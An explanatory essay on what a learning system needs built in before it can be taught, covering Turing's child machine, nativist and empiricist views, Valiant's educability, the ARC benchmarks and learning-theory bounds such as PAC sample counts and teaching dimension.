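# What a Learning System Must Have Built In Before It Can Be Taught

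## What is built in, what is learned and what is taught

Teaching is one way a person, an animal or a machine learns to do something it could not do before, but it works only on a learner equipped for it. A six-year-old may learn a great deal from an arithmetic lesson, while a dog learns very little from it and a stone learns nothing. The learner needs some way of changing in response to what happens to it, some form in which to store what it has learned, and some way of taking in what the teacher offers. Philosophers have long asked how much of this must be built in and how much experience can supply. Psychologists now study the question in infants, and engineers answer it, often without noticing, whenever they build a machine that learns.

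Built-in structure is the learning rules, forms of representation and knowledge that a learner has before the teaching in question begins. Instruction is information that a teacher gives on purpose to improve the learner. A child who touches a hot stove learns something without instruction.

Suppose a teacher wants to teach addition to a learner that can already count. The learner can recite the numbers in order from any starting point and stop after a given number of steps, but it has never seen a plus sign. Counting is a primitive for this learner, meaning an operation that it has at the start and does not define through others. Adding 3 to 5 amounts to starting at 5 and counting on three steps, but the learner still has to put counting to this new use, keep the result for next time, and connect the teacher's marks or words with the numbers it already handles. Addition can also be built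 in rather than taught, as it is in a pocket calculator. A built-in ability to count is not enough to make a system teachable, since a recording of a voice counting to a hundred can, in a sense, count, but cannot be taught anything.

### Turing's child machine

The modern version of the question comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. The paper is best known for the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Its last section discusses how to produce a machine that could play the game well.

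One way was to write the whole program by hand, but Turing wanted something quicker. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that at this rate some sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits, which is consistent with his estimate that a good player would need at most roughly a billion binary digits of storage.

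Turing then asked how an adult human mind gets to be the way it is, and attributed it to the mind's state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed writing a program for the child's mind and educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If there was so little mechanism, programmers could write it easily, and the education might take about as much work as a human child's does.

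Turing hoped that the child's brain was like a notebook with many blank sheets, but he had no evidence about infants to support this. He had suggested something similar in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, where he described the infant cortex as an "unorganized machine" which education then organizes. In 1950 he wrote that opinions might vary on how simple the child machine should be, and that one could instead build in a complete system of logical inference. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton reads Turing as recommending this richer option over learning from blank sheets, though Turing's own wording leaves the choice open. Turing was sure that the child program and the education process are closely connected, so an experimenter has to teach one child machine, see how well it learns, and then try another.

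### How a machine's rules can change

Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical. A computer's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, so the rules never change, and these readers might wonder what is left for the machine to learn.

His answer was that the rules which change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He invited the reader to think of the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws come and go beneath it. (The comparison is a little loose, since the Constitution also provides for its own amendment.)

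The mechanism is easier to see in Turing's description of a digital computer earlier in the paper. The machine has a store, which holds numbers and the current table of instructions, an executive unit, which performs single operations such as an addition, and a control, which fetches instructions from the store and makes sure the machine carries them out in the right order. The engineers fix the control permanently, but an instruction can write into the store and so change the other instructions held there. In Muggleton's modern terms, a universal machine acts as an interpreter, so it can treat rules as data and alter them.

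The counting learner's fixed rule might be to look up the procedure stored under each sign it meets, carry it out, and revise it if the teacher objects to the result. Before the first lesson, nothing is stored under the plus sign. Later the entry reads "start at the first number and count on by the second", but the fixed rule is unchanged. In an artificial neural network, the changeable part is the weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another), and the fixed part includes the procedure that adjusts them.

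This resolves the paradox, but it requires something to be built in. A learner may well acquire better ways of learning and store them alongside everything else it knows, but it must already have some means of carrying them out.

### Four variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, offers a convenient way to sort what might be there. He was disputing the claim that a game-playing program had started from a blank slate, and he wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

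cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In the counting learner, a would include the procedure for revising a stored rule after a mistake, and r might be tally marks, decimal digits or positions on a rough scale of size. The order of the numbers would belong to k if the learner had it from birth, and the lessons would belong to e. Marcus does not say what the function f is or how to measure any of its inputs, so the formula classifies the inputs but cannot be used to calculate anything. It also uses e for both education and "other experience", which Turing separated.

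According to Marcus, a true blank slate would have k and r set to zero and a set to some minimal value, such as an operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. It would learn everything else from experience. Marcus attributes the blank-slate view to the philosopher John Locke, who compared the mind to white paper, and a similar view to the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten candidates for innate machinery, including representations of objects and causality. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

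Marcus argues that neither a nor r can be zero, and the counting learner shows why a cannot be. Suppose the teacher shows it that 2 and 2 give 4. Both addition and multiplication fit. A second example, 2 and 3 give 5, rules out multiplication. But no number of small sums can rule out a procedure that agrees with addition up to 100 and answers 0 after that. If the learner goes on to add large numbers correctly, something other than the examples made it prefer the ordinary rule. This is its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data.

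A learner also has a hypothesis space, the set of rules or functions it can consider. Muggleton's history of Turing's wartime codebreaking describes one of known size. The Bombe, a machine Turing designed with Gordon Welchman, searched 17,576 (26³) possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine and used intercepted messages to eliminate all but a few. If the right setting had been outside that set, more messages would not have helped. A narrow hypothesis space is therefore a strong inductive bias, and a risky one if the designer has left out the right hypothesis.

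Engineers routinely build things into neural networks without calling them innate. Marcus lists some choices that go into almost any network before it sees its first example: the number of layers, the number of units in each, what the inputs and outputs stand for, the learning rule and how fast it adjusts the weights. He complains that few researchers defend these choices as claims about what a mind needs at the start.

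### Nativists and empiricists

Nativists and empiricists differ over where concepts and knowledge come from. *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Mark Cain's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who holds that it belongs to the individual's initial state, or develops from that state without outside input. An empiricist holds that the individual acquires it through experience. Plato and the contemporary linguist Noam Chomsky are the usual examples of nativists, and John Locke and David Hume are the usual examples of empiricists.

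The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) that Marcus's blank slate misrepresents the empiricists. When Locke called the mind blank, he meant that it had no ideas in it, but he assumed that people are born with faculties such as memory and the ability to compare and combine ideas. Buckner seems right, and in Marcus's notation, Locke's kind of empiricist sets k to zero but allows a to be quite large.

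Both camps accept a good deal of innate structure and disagree mostly about how specialized it is. Buckner contrasts a domain-specific prey detector, which responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, with a domain-general memory, which can store any experience. Most proposals fall somewhere between the two. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence (2024) state the difference in terms of the acquisition base, the collection of all psychological structures that are not themselves learned. Empiricists largely confine it to representations for sensing and moving, together with domain-general learning mechanisms. Their opponents accept all of these and add abstract representations and mechanisms specialized for particular subjects. About the counting learner, the two sides would ask whether its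 grasp of number grew out of general-purpose learning or out of something that dealt with number from the beginning.

### Built in, relative to a starting point

The acquisition base excludes everything learned, however early. Teachers hardly ever meet a learner who has only that base. A child starts school with about six years of experience, all of which is already in place for the teacher's purposes. What counts as built in therefore depends on the point at which learning is taken to begin.

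The choice of starting point matters even more for machines because of pretraining, the first, general training of a neural network on a large body of data. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents from the internet. Those documents belong under e if the starting point is before pretraining, but if it is when a user types the first lesson, whatever the model learned from them is built-in structure.

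Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, taught addition to networks on both sides of this line. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. The smallest one they trained had 10.6 million weights, all initially set at random. It read sums one character at a time and could not count, so 7 and 8 were at first just two different characters to it. It never reached perfect accuracy when trained on ordinary sums such as 128+367=495, but it did when trained on the same sums with the answer written backwards, as 594. Reversing the answer helps because the network then starts with the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, whereas the first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers because of carrying.

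The researchers also taught addition to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early pretrained language models from OpenAI. The models added poorly without this training, but a small number of examples brought them to a reasonable level. Writing answers backwards, which had helped the untrained network so much, could make a pretrained model worse, because it had already learned the usual way of writing sums. How well a lesson works therefore depends on the learner's starting state, and earlier learning can hinder as well as help.

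Nobody can tell from a learner's behavior alone what was built in and what it learned. Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public record of the smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It has one category for networks whose weights were learned from data by a general training method, and another for networks whose weights someone set by hand. A network from each category could give identical answers to every sum.

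In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of knowledge built in. Patel objected that evolution really hands down an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. In Marcus's notation, evolution would supply a (algorithms) and pretraining would supply k (knowledge). Karpathy granted that the point was subtle but replied that pretraining does both, since the network picks up facts and also forms internal circuits that let it learn in new ways.

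Learning can itself produce a new way of learning. The main example is in-context learning, in which a network does a new task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its weights. A suitably trained network given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, followed by a lone 4, will find the line on which the pairs lie and answer 9. Researchers have not settled how networks do this. In-context learning illustrates the fixed-rules paradox well because the weights, which changed during training, now stay fixed while the text in the input changes how the network responds.

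### Forms of instruction

Different forms of instruction require different things of the learner. The simplest form is reward. The counting learner offers an answer to 5+3, and the teacher signals whether it is right or wrong. The learner needs only to produce answers and become more likely to repeat the rewarded ones, but this is slow. The sum of two single digits can be anything from 0 to 18, so being told an answer is wrong rules out only one of nineteen possibilities. Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, and wanted a separate channel for orders in a symbolic language.

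A teacher can also choose examples. The learner sees the correct answers to these and relies on its inductive bias to generalize to the rest. The choice of examples affects how well it does this. If a teacher draws pairs of numbers below a thousand at random, only about one pair in ten thousand will consist of two single digits. Lee and colleagues included all hundred single-digit sums in their lessons and balanced the number of carries, and their network became more accurate on all kinds of sums.

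A teacher demonstrating addition shows the working as well as the answer (8 and 7 make 15, write 5, carry 1). Lee and colleagues found that the more of the working they wrote out, the fewer examples a network trained from scratch needed. The network had to learn to produce the steps as well as the result, but each step was easier than the whole sum. Even so, the networks did badly on sums of a length left out of their training, so they had learned something less than the general rule.

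Explicit instruction states the lesson in a language, as a rule, a recipe or an order. For example, the rule "To add the second number to the first, start at the first and count on as many steps as the second" covers every pair of whole numbers. Explicit instruction is the most concise form of teaching, but it also requires the learner to have the most abilities already. The learner has to know the words, work out which number is which, and turn the sentence into actions. It also has to keep two counts at once, one of the number it has reached and one of the steps it has taken. A learner that can't do this won't gain the ability by hearing the rule.

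## Setting a test for whether a system can be taught

Researchers have to decide what a system should be able to do after it is taught before they can work out what it needs at the start. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a list of jobs as the standard, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant a mathematical definition, and the AI researcher François Chollet a measure of efficiency. A system could do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

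### Jobs as a test

Nilsson, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), argued that AI would reach the human level only when machines could do most of what people do for pay. He wanted one general-purpose system that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate system engineered for each task. It would start with built-in capabilities that were "minimal, although extensive", which presumably means that even the smallest workable set is large. In the abstract, he names only one of these capabilities, the ability to improve through learning, which he mentions "along with many other abilities".

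In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) presented an "employment test" alongside the Turing test. His sample jobs, taken from America's Job Bank's list of more than 1,500, include paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counselor.

Employers had already defined these tasks, so AI researchers could not choose ones that suited their systems. But a system can do a job without having been taught it. An engineer could in principle pass the test with 1,500 separate programs, which Nilsson did not want. To test teachability, an examiner would have to pick a job that the system cannot yet do and train the system as an employer trains a newcomer.

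Such training takes a lot for granted, such as that a new dishwasher knows what a plate is. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, similarly warns that designers of human tests assume everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence, so the results can mislead when a machine takes the test. If a system failed at this job, its employer would not know whether it was unable to learn or had never come across a plate.

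### Valiant's three pillars

In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant (2024) tries to say what makes a system teachable in any subject. He defines educability as the combination of three abilities, which he calls pillars, and gives a formal model for each.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, is a model of learning from examples. A learner sees labeled examples, such as pictures marked "elephant" or "not elephant", and has to find a rule for labeling new ones. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule is right about most new examples, and if the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

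A system can also be teachable by explicit instruction, which for Valiant includes computer programs. The model here is Turing's universal machine, which can carry out the steps of any other machine once it has a description of that machine, which serves as the lesson.

The remaining pillar is chaining, which means combining pieces of knowledge that the learner may have picked up at very different times and in different ways. Someone who knows that a shop closes at six and that the bus there takes an hour can work out that leaving at half past five is too late. Valiant models this with a system called Robust Logic, which works even with rules that are right only most of the time.

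Valiant adds a Mind's Eye, roughly a working memory, where all this happens. It represents a situation as a few labeled tokens. A cup in a cupboard would be two tokens, labeled "cup" and "cupboard", linked by the relation "inside". He also requires free use of symbolic names, so that a teacher can attach any word to a new concept.

According to Valiant, all three pillars together describe what sets humans apart from other species, and no two are enough. He compares them to Newton's laws of motion, which explain far more together than any one does alone. The paper reports no experiment testing this, but we can imagine a system missing each pillar. A conventional computer program can follow stated procedures and chain them together, but without learning from examples it cannot recognize an elephant, because nobody knows how to state the rule. An animal that learned from experience and planned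 ahead, but could not take in explanations, would have to discover physics for itself. A pupil without chaining might know both facts about the shop and still not conclude that it is closed.

Each ability seems necessary for an education of the human kind, but a designer may not need to build in all three separately. A universal machine can run any program, including one that learns from examples or chains rules together. In principle, a system that could only follow instructions might therefore be taught the other two abilities. Valiant accepts a version of this for methods of reasoning, which he says may be inborn, learned or taught, although he treats the basic chaining mechanism as part of the system.

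Simpler kinds of teaching need less. A dog can learn a trick from rewards without understanding any explanation. Valiant agreed in an interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* that apes can sometimes copy a complicated task after a demonstration, and said that humans are special in how the three abilities work together. He deliberately leaves out vision, motor skills and emotions because other species have them. A system could therefore be fully educable by his definition and still lack the vision and motor skills to help a roofer.

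### Chollet's efficiency and the ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (its built-in structure) and its experience. On this view, a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence by itself. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after three rounds and the other after three thousand. The quick player looks like the better learner, unless that player has spent years playing a nearly identical game.

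Chollet built the ARC puzzles on this definition. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and specialist knowledge and rely only on core knowledge, the early understanding of objects, places, number and agents that some psychologists think is innate. If all solvers have about the same priors, differences in their scores should reflect differences in learning.

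Progress was slow for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the test's second version, reports that the winning program of 2020 solved 20% of a private set of puzzles. By early 2024 the best score had risen only to around 34%, although developers had made language models more than 10,000 times larger over the same period. The first two versions of the test no longer separate the best systems from people. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

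The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs for each level compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they do. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

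Chollet (2026) reported at the launch that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had closed that gap, scoring 99.9% in September under the more favorable of two test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that it beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027, and Faisal (2026) says in *ARC Prize 2026* that it will test the ability to come up with new ideas.

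### Knowledge that looks like learning

These scores count the actions a player takes inside a game but leave out the player's earlier experience. Language models start with far more than core knowledge, and some had already seen ARC puzzles before being tested. OpenAI's o3 had trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles before it scored 75.7% on the benchmark in December 2024, as Chollet noted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024).

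A model's output can also show prior exposure to a test. ARC puzzles usually reach a language model as grids of digits that stand for colors. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) describes models that used the correct colors although nobody had told them which digit stood for which color, presumably because they had learned this in training. This does not show that they had memorized any answers, but a solver that already knows the format, and perhaps the usual kinds of rule, has less to learn. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, discuss such cases as a new form of contamination, the leaking of test material into training.

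One remedy is to control everything the learner has seen. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Those scores are far below GPT-6.2's, but Vakde can say exactly what the model was trained on. The test puzzles were still not wholly new, since every concept they require also occurs in the training puzzles.

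A test can also miss learning that took place. A language model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that passes it the grids and sends back its moves. In July 2026 the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and summarize long histories instead of losing them.

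ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, and its best score with the standard harness was 62.7%. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Memory seems to matter more here than reasoning effort, since TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting.

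The higher figure still counts, even though the harness contributed to it, because an adapter that gives the model a memory before the game begins is part of its built-in structure. But it is a score for the model and the adapter together.

### A test that includes a lesson

ARC-AGI-3 has no teacher. A perfect score shows that a system can learn by exploring, but not whether it can learn from an explanation. To test that, the examiner has to give the system a lesson and measure how much it changes the system's performance.

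Valiant suggested to Carroll that a one-hour test of educability should cover only information the person receives during that hour. Carroll objected that the person might have thought about something similar before. Valiant agreed that this was the difficulty and suggested using artificial questions or a very obscure subject.

Suppose the examiner invents an operation called "zib", which doubles the first number and adds the second, so 3 zib 4 is 10. The learner takes a pre-test, hears the rule, and takes a post-test with new pairs of small numbers. A transfer test follows, with kinds of problems the lesson did not cover. One might be (3 zib 4) zib 2, which is 22. In another, a farmer might have 3 zib 4 sheep and sell half of them, so the learner has to combine the new rule with something it already knew.

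A control group takes the same tests but gets an irrelevant lesson of the same length, perhaps on the rules of an invented card game. This shows how much scores rise just from having seen the questions before. If the learner is a machine, the examiner can copy it so that both groups start from exactly the same state, whereas two groups of people always differ a little.

The scores in this table are invented.

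| Learner and lesson | Pre-test | Post-test | Transfer test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learner A, zib lesson | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| Learner A, irrelevant lesson | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Learner B, zib lesson | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Learner B, irrelevant lesson | 80% | 90% | 86% |

The zib lesson helped Learner A much more than Learner B, even though B has the best post-test score. The post-test score alone therefore doesn't show which learner is the better pupil. A improved by 80 points with the lesson and 10 without it, so the lesson added about 70 points. B improved by 12 points with it and 10 without, a difference of only about 2. B may already have known the rule, perhaps because somebody had posted it online before B's training. On the transfer test, the lesson gave A an advantage of 50 points, which suggests that A learned something more general than how to answer the post-test.

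B started at 80% and had little room to improve, so none of this shows that it is hard to teach. The examiner needs to try it on something it has not already learned.

A pre-test and a control group can still miss a skill that the learner already has under another name. Suppose "zib" were just a new word for multiplication. A learner that could already multiply would fail the pre-test because it did not know the word, then get everything right after a one-sentence lesson. The control group would keep failing. The teaching would look highly effective, although the learner had learned only a new word for something it could already do.

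The examiner can reduce this risk by choosing the rule at random after the learner's training has ended, and teaching different copies of the learner different rules. One copy might be told that zib means doubling the first number and adding the second, and another that it means tripling the second and adding the first. If each copy answers by its own rule, the answers must depend on the lesson. They also depend on prerequisites, the concepts a learner needs before it can use a lesson. A learner that cannot double a number will fail the first version even if it is teachable in other ways, so the examiner should test doubling and adding beforehand.

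Chollet's definition suggests recording how much instruction the learner needed, too. If one learner scores 85% on the post-test after hearing a single sentence and another needs 400 worked examples to reach the same score, the first learned more efficiently. The examiner could also teach the same rule by reward, by examples and by explicit statement to see which forms of instruction the learner can use.

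### Whether language models have only the first pillar

Valiant wrote in December 2024 that current AI systems essentially implement one pillar, learning from examples. Earlier that year, he had told Carroll that nobody had proved language models could do anything beyond predicting text, such as reasoning.

That is a more accurate description of how the models get their abilities than of the abilities themselves. A system that learns only from examples may still learn to chain rules or follow instructions. For instance, a system can predict the next line of a worked solution more easily if it can carry out the steps.

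The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence of chaining. ARC Prize examined the notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing. In one game, Astra recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and a sequence of changes to make to them. In another, it recorded the player's position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. The notes are close to Valiant's Mind's Eye, with objects, labels and rules for updating them, written in a shorthand that Astra made up. When it could also run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, later added rules for combat, and then added a model of the moving patrols, combining things it had learned at different points in the game.

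In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by these symbolic models of the games but said the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. The games don't show whether Astra could learn a job in Nilsson's sense, either. These are good reasons to doubt that the ability extends everywhere, but a system with no chaining at all could not have played as Astra did.

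The games are a weaker test of learning from explicit instruction, since they provide none. Zeng and colleagues come closer with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with theirs, with no change to its weights. The model could use a prescribed method, though some of the improvement came from the software that organized the work. A more direct test is to type the zib lesson into a chatbot, and it would be surprising if a current one failed.

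Valiant's definition requires more than this. An educable system absorbs an instruction and can apply it from then on. A language model that learns zib from a message can use the rule as long as the message, or a note about it, remains in its input. In a new conversation with nothing carried over, the model must be told again what zib means.

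## Calculating how much structure learning from examples needs

A learner that considers every possible rule can memorize examples, but it cannot learn anything from them about new cases. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

Suppose a trainee in a depot has to learn which parcels go by air and which by road. Each parcel has ten yes/no features, such as whether it is heavy, fragile or going abroad, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of parcel. A rule assigns air or road to every kind, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. Once the trainee knows the right answer for 1,000 kinds, 24 kinds remain, and 2^24 rules, or nearly 17 million, still fit. Exactly half of these rules send any given remaining kind by air, because for each rule that does, there is another that differs only in sending that kind by road. The trainee has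 therefore seen almost 98% of the kinds but has no more reason to choose air than road for the next one.

Mitchell concluded that a learner needs an inductive bias. He suggested several, including knowledge of the subject, a preference for simple rules, and knowledge of where the examples come from.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this argument to every possible learner. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version just by counting. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each answer. In the depot case, n is 1,024, k is 2 and m is 1,000.

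In 1996 David Wolpert proved a better-known version about averages. Across all yes/no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average, so one that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. There is also a worst-case version. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) explains that the worst case is when all inputs are equally common, and that the learner then needs training data at least half the size of the input space. In the depot that would be 512 parcels.

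Wolpert's average gives all 2^1024 rules the same weight, but real depots don't choose their rules at random. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and stating a typical one takes about 1,024 bits, one for each kind of parcel. Stating "heavy parcels go by road" takes very few.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this reply precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also found that networks tend towards simple patterns even outside the subjects they were designed for. A small network built for images did well on tables of data about topics such as airline delays when each column was turned into a pixel, although such tables have no spatial structure.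 Untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, produced short repeating sequences much more often than irregular ones.

A learner needs some bias, though Goldblum and colleagues are right that the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to design a special learner for every problem. They conclude that the theorems should play no part in deciding which biases to build in, but they also recommend a flexible hypothesis space with a mild preference for simple rules, which is itself a bias.

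Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner needs a starting bias even to pick up that preference from earlier problems. The same counting applies, with each earlier problem serving as a single example. They illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each wired to compute one function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day the creatures receive one number, and only those that output that same number survive. If the first population is spread evenly over all possible functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution therefore also needs a starting bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature provides one, because molecules form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

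### How many random examples are enough

The number of examples a learner needs depends partly on how accurate it has to be. In PAC learning, Valiant's model of learning from examples, the designer sets an allowed error ε and an allowed chance of failure δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then at least 95% of the time, training should produce a trainee that sorts at least 90% of new parcels correctly. Training cannot succeed every time, because a random batch of parcels may be unrepresentative.

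Let H be the trainee's hypothesis space and |H| the number of rules in it. Assume that H contains the right rule and that the trainee adopts some rule that fits all m training examples. The examples are a random sample of the parcels the trainee will later sort. Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of parcels wrong.

A bad rule gets a random parcel right with a probability below 1−ε, so it fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1−ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| exp(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

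m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The slides *Computational Learning Theory*, which accompany a chapter of Mitchell's textbook, credit this result to David Haussler (1988).

A conjunction is a rule whose conditions must all hold, such as "heavy, going abroad and not fragile". It can require, forbid or ignore each of the ten features, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, conjunctions. ln(59,049) is about 11 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 10 × (11 + 3), or 140 examples. The table gives the same calculation for other hypothesis spaces.

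| Rules the trainee considers | Number of rules | Bits to specify one | Random examples that suffice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A single feature decides | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Conjunctions of exactly three conditions | 960 | 10 | 99 |
| All conjunctions | 59,049 | 16 | 140 |
| All rules | 2^1024 | 1,024 | 7,128 |

With no restriction on the rules, the bound is about seven times the number of kinds of parcel, partly because random examples repeat and partly because the bound is conservative. If all kinds were equally common, the trainee would have seen 90% of them after about 2,360 parcels. The trainee would then reach the 90% target, but only by memorizing.

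Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, doubling the number of rules raises the number of examples needed by only about seven. A designer who isn't sure whether a rule belongs in the hypothesis space can usually include it without needing many more examples. Goldblum and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the choice of learner. An engineer who tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picks the best can be 99% confident that its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

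The bound guarantees that a rule which fits will probably do well, but not that the learner can find one quickly. For conjunctions, Valiant's 1984 paper, *A theory of the learnable*, gave a fast method. The learner starts with a list of every condition and its opposite, then removes any that a positive example doesn't meet. If a fragile parcel goes by air, the learner removes "not fragile" from the list.

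The bound also doesn't help a designer choose between hypothesis spaces of the same size. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps every number to itself. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits equally well, and it maps 0 to 9. The obvious function belongs to a class of 361 straight lines and the cubic to a class of 361 cubics that all begin x³ − 4x², so counting hypotheses gives no reason to prefer the lines.

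### Networks that could fit anything

The bound is nearly useless when applied directly to neural networks. The smallest network that Lee and colleagues taught to add had 10.6 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the bound is more than two billion examples, although there are only a million sums of two numbers below a thousand.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine the usual explanation that training selects simple functions from the many that fit the data. They point out that the classical guarantees depend on the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner chooses from, while this newer explanation relies on the simplicity of the one function it selects. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of that one function to good performance on new data.

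Goldblum and colleagues do use a theorem that a single function will probably generalize if it fits the data and has a short description. But the theorem holds for any description language fixed in advance, including one in which the cubic has a shorter description than the straight line. So Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that calling a function simple does not explain why it works. There is good empirical evidence that the patterns networks learn most readily resemble those common in the world, but a designer cannot derive this from the mathematics.

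### What a teacher can save

A teacher who knows the rule can use far fewer than 140 examples by choosing them well. Suppose parcels go by air if they are heavy, going abroad and not fragile. The teacher first shows the trainee two air parcels. One has none of the other seven features and the other has all of them, so none of the seven can matter. The teacher then shows three road parcels that match the first air parcel except that one is light, one is staying in the country and one is fragile. Each shows that one of the conditions is necessary, and only one conjunction now fits all five examples.

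Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a class of rules as the fewest examples a teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in the class. They assumed only that the learner adopts some rule in the class that fits the examples it has seen. They proved that a conjunction with r conditions on n features takes r+2 examples, or n+1 if that is smaller, so with ten features no conjunction takes more than 11.

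Five air-or-road answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so most of the information must come from the teacher's choice of parcels. The trainee could also choose which parcels to ask about. Sixteen questions would be enough if each could rule out half the conjunctions, but usually no question can. A conjunction with ten conditions sends only one kind of parcel by air, so the trainee might ask about a thousand kinds before finding it.

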